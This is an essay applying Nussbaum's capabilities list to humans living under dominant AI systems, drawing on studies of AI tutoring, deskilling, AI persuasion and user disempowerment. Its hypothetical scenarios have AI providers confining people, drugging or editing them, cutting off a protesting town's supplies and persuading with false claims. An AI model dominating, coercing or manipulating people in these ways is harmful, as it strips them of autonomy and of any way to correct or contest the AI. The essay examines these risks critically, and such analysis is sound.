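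The humans in the opening memoir build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, they watch the colonies die, because studying disease was never one of their tasks. In another memoir, humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters build vast anteater farms and release the anteaters beside the colonies. Some ants die as a result, and nobody could explain to the others what an anteater farm is.

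Restricting the humans makes them safer but less useful. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain a fungus. If they may act only in ways an ant would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal. The final memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decided after some controversy that the ants would probably like a few of them to travel at close to the speed of light.

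The same dilemma could arise in medicine. An AI doctor that acted only on reasoning its patients could follow might have to withhold a cure. Without that restriction, an AI doctor rewarded for each recovery might spread a mild infection in order to treat it.

But the comparison fails in an important way, because people can speak. A patient can tell an AI doctor where it hurts, ask why a treatment should work, refuse it, or complain afterwards that it made her worse. People also already understand germ theory. An AI system limited to giving advice could describe a new fungus to human doctors, who could make a drug from it themselves, as long as they still had laboratories and knew how to use them.

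Conitzer grants that the analogy is strained in places. For example, humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI systems. He also considers that AI might end up only somewhat ahead of people, who could then still weigh in on decisions with enough effort and help. He doubts this. People still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century, which he takes as a hint that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. But patients don't need that kind of understanding to report that a pill causes nausea. In ordinary health care, speech probably closes most of the gap between people and a more intelligent provider. Speech helps less when the provider offers something no patient can picture, such as a rebuilt immune system that will alter the patient's moods in forty years, and it doesn't help at all if the provider doesn't act on what people say.

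Resources can supply life and bodily health, including protection from a decline so severe that life stops being worth living. People need enough years and care, but they don't need as much as others have. A woman who lives to 85 loses nothing if AI systems last forever. Resources don't settle when to stop treating her, however, because treatment she has refused violates her bodily integrity even if it does her a lot of good.

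### Free movement

Unlimited goods would include roads, vehicles and even spaceships, but anyone entitled to turn travellers back could still do so. Free movement therefore depends on the travellers' standing.

A country can give its people free movement even though armies close their bases and homeowners lock their doors. AI systems could presumably close their data centres and power plants too without pushing anyone below the threshold. Confining everyone to a shelter is much harder to defend. A sealed city the size of France could hold 8 billion people at a lower density than Paris has today. It could have good trains and large parks, and everyone could travel wherever they liked inside it. But if the AI systems had made the rest of the planet uninhabitable and still came and went as they pleased, the residents would be equal to one another in movement but not to the AI systems. The city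 would fall short even without that inequality, because its providers would have made it impossible for a resident to leave if she wanted to.

A kinder motive could lead to the same confinement. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants but keep the ants on Earth, because the Ant Hill is sacred and moving it would violate the concept. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if their hills would be slightly different.

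Travel permits are a less dramatic example. Suppose AI systems approved every application within a second but could refuse one without giving a reason. People could go wherever they wanted, but only by the systems' favour, like Pettit's subjects with their ruler's helicopters, and they could not appeal a refusal.

### Safety from assault

Material goods can do much to reduce violence between people. Street lighting and refuges help, as does an income that lets someone leave a violent partner. AI police who arrived within a minute would probably help more than any of these. Nussbaum's wording specifically includes violence at home, which human police have often handled badly. People living under AI care might be safer from violence than anyone has ever been.

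People would not have the same protection against the AI systems as they have against one another. If those systems held all the force, they could presumably switch off any armour or guard drones they had given people. People's safety would then depend on the systems' restraint, or on some AI systems stopping others, and living at the mercy of whoever holds force is a political problem as well as a physical one. The law might also treat the two sides differently. For example, a man who smashed a delivery robot might go to prison, while a robot that broke a man's arm might only get a software update. Humans would then be protected equally from one another, but plainly not equally with the AI systems, so this clause depends on standing too.

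An AI could assault people without malice. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps humans around but edits them to suit itself, much as conservation-minded people might edit parasites out of nature. They also imagine one that separates people so that they can't kill each other. Separation would end violence between people, but also free movement and most of the relationships that Nussbaum lists under affiliation.

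They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions, of their view that an AI's care for people does them no good unless it is exactly the right kind of care. They argue that having some humanlike values is different from having all human values at a low weight. It is hard to check their claim that the right kind of care is so narrowly defined, but the examples do show that a provider could keep everyone alive and healthy while violating their bodily integrity. The violation need not be as drastic as redesigning people. A drug in the water supply that made everyone calmer would be a violation even if crime and blood pressure both fell.

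### Having children on a fixed allotment

Nussbaum's item on bodily integrity also includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. These depend mostly on other willing people, so AI systems could provide for them largely by not interfering. AI systems could also supply contraception, fertility treatment and safe childbirth in any quantity, but reproduction is more complicated because the children need resources too.

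Suppose AI systems fix humanity's power allotment at the present 19,000 gigawatts, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Each person's share then halves about every 70 years. After about 315 years, it has fallen from 2.3 kilowatts to the 100 watts that a human body burns, with nothing left to heat a room or run a hospital.

The AI systems might promise 2.3 kilowatts to each person instead. If the population grew by 1 percent a year for 1,000 years, it would increase about 21,000-fold, from the present 8.2 billion to about 170 trillion, with less than one square metre of land per person. These people would use about 400 million gigawatts, more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. Demand would exceed that sunlight after roughly 915 years. Moving into space would only postpone the problem, because the Sun's whole output is about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, and growth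 at the same rate would use that up in about another 2,200 years.

The population may never grow as this calculation assumes. Clamons mentions that it is expected to peak in the 2080s, and in most countries birth rates have fallen without any limit on births. But if the children of large families tend to have large families too, growth could resume. AI systems that planned thousands of years ahead would also have a reason to decide whether to limit births long before anyone felt a shortage.

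Each way of providing for extra children can leave someone worse off. If everyone shares a fixed total equally, each extra child slightly reduces everyone's share. If every family has its own fixed share, the neighbours lose nothing, but a seventh child may go hungry because of her parents' choice. Nussbaum's capabilities belong to each person, so her parents' freedom doesn't cancel her claim to food. A promise of 2.3 kilowatts per person protects her, but the total has no upper limit, and the AI systems would probably agree to it only with a cap on births. Enforcing the cap through compulsory sterilisation or abortion would clearly violate bodily integrity. Enforcing it by refusing support for extra children would again hurt the seventh child.

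Nussbaum's wording does not require that people be able to have any number of children. Choice about reproduction surely covers whether to have children, when, and with whom. It need not include a claim on others to support an unlimited number of descendants, which no society could honour forever. A limit of two children per couple might therefore be compatible with the threshold if people had debated it, adopted it for everyone and kept the power to change it. The same limit would be much harder to justify if AI systems imposed it, because people could not repeal it, or decide to use less energy each and have more children. Reproductive choice thus depends on people's standing, even though the means to reproduce are a matter of resources.

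If this conflict ever arose, Nussbaum would call it a tragic choice and look for a way to remove it. Girls' schooling and reliable contraception might delay it for centuries without any cap.

AI systems could also interfere with reproductive choice by pushing for more births. Zoos with limited space decide which animals breed, and sometimes they decide that more of them should. A provider that arranged births to increase the human population would deny people this choice just as much as one that limited births.

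## Senses, imagination, thought and emotions

Nussbaum's fourth item begins with education, and AI systems can already supply a good deal of teaching very cheaply. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared maths help from ChatGPT with help from human tutors in a trial with 274 people. Those who used ChatGPT's help improved by 17 percent, against less than 2 percent for people who got no help. They also improved more than people who used the human tutors' help, but that difference could be due to chance. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in undergraduate physics, where students made larger immediate gains with a carefully designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes.

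Books, recordings, paint and violins are cheap too, but someone who owns a violin still needs practice to play it well. As Nussbaum warns, people may lose an ability they have no chance to use.

### Learning with an AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 high-school students. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had extra instructions meant to protect learning. A control group practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms.

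During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. They had relied on the AI for answers during practice and so learned less. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* points out, that doesn't show that its users learned more than students without AI.

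Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning. If a preserved humanity surveyed its pupils to find out whether its AI schools worked, the results might make the schools look better than they were.

Most newer studies also suggest that people learn less when they use AI. Liu and colleagues, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), had people practise fraction problems with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. The AI group solved 57 percent of the test problems, fewer than the control group, and gave up on more of them. In the first experiment, weak participants could stay in the AI group by submitting the AI's answers, which would have exaggerated the difference, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes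 a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a working paper, analyses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

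*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a different result. Participants did a work task with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions came immediately afterwards and were only about that task, so they tested what people had taken in, not whether they could do a new task alone. The studies that found harm also have limits. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that the short experiments don't establish lasting loss of skill, and the study of Chinese students did not assign them to AI at random.

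A tutor that holds back answers seems to avoid most of the damage. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it refuses to answer for them. A well-meaning provider could give every child such a tutor, and Nussbaum, who accepts compulsory schooling, would have little reason to object. But she opposes pushing adults into healthy habits, so she would presumably also oppose an AI system that withheld answers from them for their own good. Whether adults kept their skills would then depend largely on whether they wanted to.

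### Skills that experts stop using

Doctors may lose skills they already have. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

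The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

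This was a before-and-after comparison in one country, so the season or some unmeasured change in the patients could explain part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the drop as an early signal and finds no other direct evidence that doctors had lost skills in this way.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had it, but made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' rate.

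| Doctors | Finding counted | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI much, since it helped them so little. Nor do the results rule out a modest decline, as the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 percent or risen by 12 percent. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results reassuring.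 Unaided detection did not fall in that study, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply improve over three years, which could hide a loss.

After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. But if AI systems ran all the hospitals, human doctors might do none, and their skill is unlikely to survive a generation without practice.

This might not be a loss of capability. A patient wants somebody to find the growth and has little reason to care who does. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure of human power that supports this view, based on how many goals a person could attain, given how the AI will behave. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, whether she uses her own skill or the AI's help. On this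 measure, losing a skill doesn't reduce her power as long as the help is dependable.

That seems right for finding polyps, which people value for the result, but it doesn't work for item 4, where the activity itself matters. A person who gets a novel's plot from an AI system hasn't read the novel, and a system that does all of her thinking hasn't enabled her to think. Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* describes a milder case from research by Melumad. People who learned about a topic through ChatGPT wrote less persuasive advice than people who used a Google search, even when the facts were the same.

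### Education without economic need

Not every lost skill matters. Nussbaum gives whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head as an example of an ability that needs no special protection. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) sees nothing wrong with a robot vacuum cleaner but objects to using a language model to write one's first academic essay. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) separates skills such as basket-weaving, which people have often given up without harm, from the core human capacities to know, create, form relationships and make an effort of will. She thinks losing these capacities is always a cause for worry because they are part of living well as a human being.

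Ferdman mainly argues that individuals can't protect these capacities by willpower alone. People develop them slowly, through practice and mistakes, in surroundings that invite them to, as a library invites reading. She calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they offer few such invitations and discourage people from making up for what is missing. A washing machine is harmless on its own, but if machines take over writing, searching, planning and entertainment at once, only "virtuous superheroes" will keep practising.

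One might reply that people keep up the skills they value for their own sake. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but millions of people still play. People run although they own cars, and choirs rehearse music they could hear sung better on a recording. Rao's *'Deskilling'* quotes *The Atlantic*'s advice to "resist the tug of sentimentality" about obsolete abilities. The pocket calculator is an encouraging precedent. According to Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*, critics feared that it would destroy arithmetic, but research generally found that students with steady access to one used a wider range of problem-solving approaches.

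Ferdman answers that people have to learn to value a skill. A good teacher passes on a sense that the skill is worth having, and someone who has only practised it superficially can't know what mastery offers. Adults who loved algebra before AI took over might keep doing it, but their grandchildren might never find out that there was anything to love. She adds that people pass on this sense much more easily in person. That may be true, though many people have come to love a subject through a book by someone they never met.

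The studies of AI tutors and endoscopy can't settle the matter, because they concern today's tools and people who still have reasons to learn. The Turkish students had grades to earn and the Polish doctors had patients to protect. Without those reasons, people might practise even less. On the other hand, students want to get assigned homework out of the way, while someone who takes up the violin for pleasure has no reason to let a robot practise for her.

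The result would probably vary by skill. People could go on learning music and chess without an economy, because these are fun and a way to impress one another. Statistics and the close reading of long legal documents are less fun, and few people would learn them to impress a neighbour. A preserved humanity could therefore lose these skills, even though it would need them to check an AI provider's health figures, audit its food supply or notice that the provider had rewritten a guarantee.

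Schools could require the duller subjects, as they do now. Nussbaum gives a reason unrelated to wages, quoting Adam Smith's remark that people without education are "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their nature. But someone would have to insist on it, and parents who had never used algebra themselves might eventually stop insisting. Education therefore needs practice as well as resources, and the practice depends on human institutions continuing to require it.

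### Works of one's own choice

AI systems could give everyone every book, film and recording ever made, along with new ones on request. People can make things without being better at it than machines, though they need practice and usually some contact with others, as a playwright needs actors. If readers all preferred AI novels, human novelists would lose their audience but not the ability or freedom to write. They might even keep some readers, because people can value a work for reasons other than its quality, as parents do at school concerts.

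People also have to be able to choose the works themselves, and a provider can limit that choice without banning anything. Ferdman compares today's recommender systems to vending machines that keep people on familiar content. She would prefer systems that work more like a toolbox and sometimes offer people things they did not expect and may not like at first. If AI systems chose everything a child saw from birth, the child might always get what they wanted but have had very little part in forming their own tastes. A public library with open shelves would be a cheap partial remedy.

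### Free expression and religion

AI systems that held all the force might well allow complete freedom of speech, including mockery of themselves, because nothing anyone said could threaten them. But Nussbaum calls for "guarantees", and a permission that the AI systems could withdraw at any time is not one. The free speech clause therefore depends on standing, as does the freedom to practise a religion.

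Nussbaum says that preventing people from using abilities they have already developed is like imprisoning them. AI systems could prevent people from using their abilities without arresting anyone. For instance, they could distribute a comedian's jokes about neighbours immediately but delay jokes about AI systems for a few weeks. They could also publish a billion articles a day, which would make a human essayist's work very hard to find even if the essayist were free to write.

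Equality with AI systems matters here too. Suppose AI systems may broadcast to everyone, while humans may speak only to people nearby. Humans would all be equally free to speak, but less free than AI systems. Even someone who thinks AI systems have no right to speak should be concerned, because whoever controls the channels decides what people hear about their own situation.

Free speech also supports the education clause. People who argue practise reasoning, and they practise harder if the argument might change something. Whether their arguments could change what AI systems do is a question about political control. But human communities would still have plenty to argue about among themselves, such as what to teach or whom to honour, and that might be enough to maintain their ability to reason.

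### Pleasure and pain

Pleasure probably takes fewer resources to secure than anything else on the list. Good food, music and warm baths require little, and medicine could relieve far more pain than it does now.

Nussbaum's wording covers only pain that does no good. Learning a hard skill is often unpleasant, and Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more readily after AI had spared them the difficulty. Ferdman calls the willingness to stay with something difficult "cognitive patience". A provider that removed every frustration would therefore take away some discomfort that people need. It should probably act like a good piano teacher, who treats a sore wrist at once but lets the pupil struggle with a difficult piece.

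### Love, grief and gratitude

People can't receive love as a delivery. They need other people, time together, and some assurance that nobody will separate them. Nussbaum's text says that supporting this capability means supporting the forms of human association that matter for emotional development. AI systems could do a lot of that just by leaving families and friendships alone. (AI companions might supply attachments too, though whether they can return them is a question about affiliation.)

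Better medicine would postpone grief but not eliminate it. A provider that classified grief as pain might want to treat it, and a drug that ended it within a day could be very popular. Nussbaum lists grieving among the things people should be able to do, so she doesn't regard it merely as pain to remove. People would still have that capability if the provider offered them the drug, but not if it gave the drug to every mourner without asking.

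Gratitude raises a different difficulty. A woman who depends on her provider's favour, like the subjects of Pettit's oil-rich ruler, has a reason to appear grateful whether or not she is. After enough years, she may not be sure what she feels. A guaranteed income would leave her free to be grateful or ungrateful.

### Fear when survival depends on goodwill

Ordinary worry doesn't put anyone below the threshold, because Nussbaum refers to fear and anxiety that blight a person's emotional development. She counts Vasanti's freedom from her earlier fear as an internal capability, like her skills in politics and sewing. Freedom from fear is thus partly something a person develops, and a secure food supply won't immediately produce it in someone who has spent years afraid.

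Depending on another's goodwill for survival does not necessarily make people live in fear. Everyone starts life that way, and most children with dependable parents are not terrified of starving. Children whose parents sometimes feed them and sometimes hit them often do live in fear, which suggests that the stronger party's behavior matters most. If AI systems had provided for everyone without a lapse for a century, people might very rarely worry about losing their food.

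AI systems could frighten millions of people with a single use of power, even if it directly harmed only a few. Suppose the systems cut off one town's supplies for a week after a protest. People elsewhere would eat as before, but parents would begin telling their children to be careful what they say. The systems would hardly ever need to repeat the cutoff to keep people obedient.

Unlike an infant, an adult understands that the provider could stop providing. Knowing this makes some people constantly watchful, but plenty of others live calmly beside dangers they know about. Dependence alone probably doesn't push everyone below the threshold for freedom from fear, though it leaves them exposed to a provider that might.

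People's calm is weak evidence that an arrangement with AI systems is good, since the systems could produce it by hiding their power or sedating everyone. People who hold a guaranteed endowment and have seen courts enforce it have a better reason to be calm.

### Anger and someone to answer it

Nussbaum lists "justified anger" among the emotions people should be able to feel. Anger is justified only if someone has done wrong. If AI systems are responsible for what they do, a woman can be justifiably angry with the one that provides for her when it moves her out of her house without asking. If AI systems turned out to be mere equipment, she might have no more cause to be angry with it than with a flood, though she could still be angry with whoever built it, if they were alive.

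People are often justifiably angry with someone who will never answer them, such as a dead father or a distant dictator, so the capability to feel justified anger doesn't strictly require an answer. But an angry person typically wants the other party to admit the wrong and put it right, and will eventually stop asking if nothing ever comes of it. Nussbaum's remark about unused abilities suggests that people who could never get an answer might lose some of their capacity for this kind of anger. Their grandchildren might regard a forced move as a misfortune, like bad weather, rather than a wrong.

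An answer in words alone would not be enough, because an AI system could apologise within a second and change nothing. For the anger to have a real addressee, a procedure would have to require the AI system to explain itself and, if it was in the wrong, to give the house back.

The consequences of showing anger also matter. A woman living on her brothers' loan may have good reason to be angry with them and an even better reason to hide it. Under discretionary care, everyone would be in that position with AI systems, although they could still be openly angry with their neighbours. Feeling anger takes no resources and little practice, but people's ability to show it to whoever supports them, without risking that support, depends on their standing.

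## Practical reason and the planning of one's own life

Practical reason, the sixth item on the list, is the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the plan of one's life. A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worth living, which may be a religion, or devotion to a family or a craft. Critical reflection includes asking whether a plan still makes sense, as when a forty-year-old surgeon wonders whether she went into medicine only to please her father.

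AI systems could give people plenty of time for practical reason and most of the knowledge it requires. People would still have to practise reflecting. They would also need liberty of conscience, which depends on their standing because it exists only where those with power leave other people's convictions alone. Even a generous provider could damage practical reason by arguing people out of their own views, or by advising them so well that they stopped deciding anything. It might also let them plan whatever they liked while keeping the power to cancel their plans.

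### Persuasion by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. A control group had a non-political chat with an AI.

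All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers raised money for a living and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
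|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

In the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They were still about 4 points behind afterwards. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity got about 7 pence more per person than the control conversation, and the AI got about 21 pence more.

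The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

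Someone who changes her mind about a housing policy because she has learned how it works is using practical reason well, even if another party persuaded her. But false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so the participants' main protection was the honesty of whoever was writing to them. A preserved humanity would have to rely on the honesty of AI systems in the same way.

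Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change anyone's whole conception of the good, and people probably hold a religion more firmly than an opinion about a UK policy. But people under AI care might talk with AI systems every day for decades, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas an AI system that had taught someone to read would start with far more trust.

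A speed limit on AI conversation would be a cheap safeguard, but every provider would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater. The limit would also have to apply when AI systems try to talk people out of it.

Persuasion also matters to liberty of conscience. A provider could leave every church open but talk the congregations out of attending. Liberty of conscience allows missionaries to try to change people's religion, but people can turn a missionary away, and a rival preacher can answer him. People who got all their news and medical care from one AI system would find it much harder to turn that system away.

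### Leaving decisions to AI

Many people already ask AI systems how to run their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

On one account, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she doesn't rank them that way, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

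A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. At the first of these rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential to distort beliefs.

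Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those on health, but less than 1 percent of those on software. So the risk was highest where people were planning their own lives. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. A few later regretted sending what it had written, because the words didn't feel like their own.

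The study found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. It found no clear case in that week's conversations of someone adopting the AI's value judgements. This is only weakly reassuring, because someone who had adopted them might see no reason to complain.

These figures are rough. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they usually could not tell what users did next. Claude also rated conversations with Claude. Its ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and the kind of people giving ratings may have changed.

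Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Doctors control patients' prescriptions and much of what patients know about their own health, but deferring to them usually does patients good. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

### When taking advice remains one's own choice

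A good adviser can help people plan their lives much better. A sixteen-year-old in a small town may have seen only a dozen jobs up close. An AI adviser could describe hundreds, tell her what an ordinary day is like in each, and estimate how people with her talents and debts have fared in them. A widower deciding whether to sell his house could learn how each choice would probably affect his savings and how often he would see his grandchildren. Rich people have long paid for this kind of advice, and AI systems could give it to everyone.

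Pettit's condition that a person's preference must be decisive is a useful start in judging whether a choice is still her own. If an adviser tells a girl that she should become an engineer, and she can decide to train as a baker instead and get the same help, her preference is decisive. But this can't be the whole test, because the adviser may have shaped her preference.

The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed a personalised AI adviser that learns only from its user and reasons together with her. Another philosopher, Matthieu Queloz, objects that user and adviser would not be equals. If they disagreed about what she really values, the adviser could cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she might find that hard to resist. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that she should find it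 hard to resist, just as she would be right to take it seriously if thirty friends and relatives, or her own diary, told her the same thing.

He is right about most cases, such as a man who says every January that he has become a runner. But a record of what people used to want can't show whether they are having a lapse or a change of heart. Every religious conversion looks like an outlier on the day it happens. If a lawyer of 45 wants to become a nun, more than twenty years of evidence points the other way. She can reread a diary or ask her friends separately what they remember, but she can't easily check 132 occasions that a system has picked from the thousands it recorded.

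Lang accepts that the adviser would need a built-in theory of how people's values change, that this theory would come from outside the user, and that its designers might have to disclose it. He also accepts that it is hard to verify that an adviser is not secretly promoting someone else's values. He puts protection from domination ahead of helping people reach their aspirations. His design relies on keeping third parties out of the conversation, which would be much harder under AI predominance because the adviser might be part of the same system that controls the user's housing and income.

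How much a person loses by delegating also depends on what she delegates. Someone who lets an AI choose her pension fund has usually kept control of what matters to her. Someone who asks it whether to have children because she has no view of her own has given up much more. A monk who takes a vow of obedience gives up even more, yet he chose the order, knew its rule, and can leave. Nussbaum thinks people should have the capabilities but need not use them all, so her theory allows his choice.

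Taking advice seems to remain a person's own choice if she decided what the advice was for, can find out the reasons behind it and check some of them elsewhere, and could stop taking it. The last condition is hard to meet because someone who has asked an AI about every decision since childhood may be free to stop but not know how to decide without it. Children would therefore need to make some decisions with real consequences, including a few bad ones, before they had such a good adviser.

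### Wants that shrink to fit

People who can't have something often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the preferences that result adaptive preferences. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Unlike the fox, people born under AI care might never have the want to begin with. They might never hear of anyone choosing a town to live in, and if surveyed, they would say they were satisfied.

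Nussbaum refuses to derive value from people's existing preferences, because these may be distorted. In a dispute over whether some freedom is central to human dignity, she thinks the quality of the arguments should count, not the number of supporters. She notes that for centuries people did not understand that a wife's right to refuse her husband sex was crucial to her bodily integrity. A survey at the time would probably have found few people who thought anything was missing.

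Ratings by Claude users are a small modern example of the same problem, because users mainly marked down the harm they had noticed. Among the conversations they rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, even when the conversation showed that they had come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where people had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't really theirs, often with signs of regret.

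This matters because AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from an AI, then used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Training on such a model might not make the problem worse, but it would not fix it.

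Adapting one's wants to one's circumstances is sometimes sensible. A painter who loses his sight and turns to music has not deceived himself, nor has a woman of fifty who no longer hopes to run in the Olympics. It seems to matter whether people know about the alternative and would still turn it down if they could have it. It also matters who set the limit, because an AI provider might benefit from people wanting less, whereas nobody designed aging for that purpose.

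Nussbaum's focus on capability largely answers the objection that this is condescending because it lets a philosopher tell a contented woman that her contentment doesn't count. The woman only has to have the option, which she can ignore, and nobody has to overrule her or change what she wants. A harder problem is that someone has to ask for the option first, and if everyone has adapted, nobody will. It would help if human communities lived in noticeably different ways and people could visit one another, because a visitor might see something she would want at home.

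### Plans that a stronger party can cancel

A woman who plants a vineyard waits about three years for a proper crop and hopes the vines will outlive her. Suppose AI systems let her use the land but may give it to someone else whenever they choose, though they have never done this to anyone. She can still want a vineyard and think carefully about where to put it, but a prudent person in her position might plant lettuce instead, because she could harvest it within months.

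Pettit and other republican philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. It can still change people's plans. Some people would avoid projects that took twenty years, and others would choose what they thought the AI systems liked. A man who wanted to write a history of how those systems came to power might convince himself that he had always been more interested in a safer subject.

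Nobody's plans are completely safe. Frost kills vines, and human governments take land for railways. But people can plan quite well around a power that works by known rules, such as a decent government that gives notice, states its reasons, pays for the land and lets the owner go to court. Under discretionary care, AI systems could publish such rules and follow them for years, which would help a great deal, but they could also drop the rules at any time, even just before a harvest.

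Under a guaranteed endowment, the woman would own the vineyard and could reasonably plan decades ahead, as long as AI systems kept enforcing her title against themselves. She would still have no say over the rules on water or pesticides.

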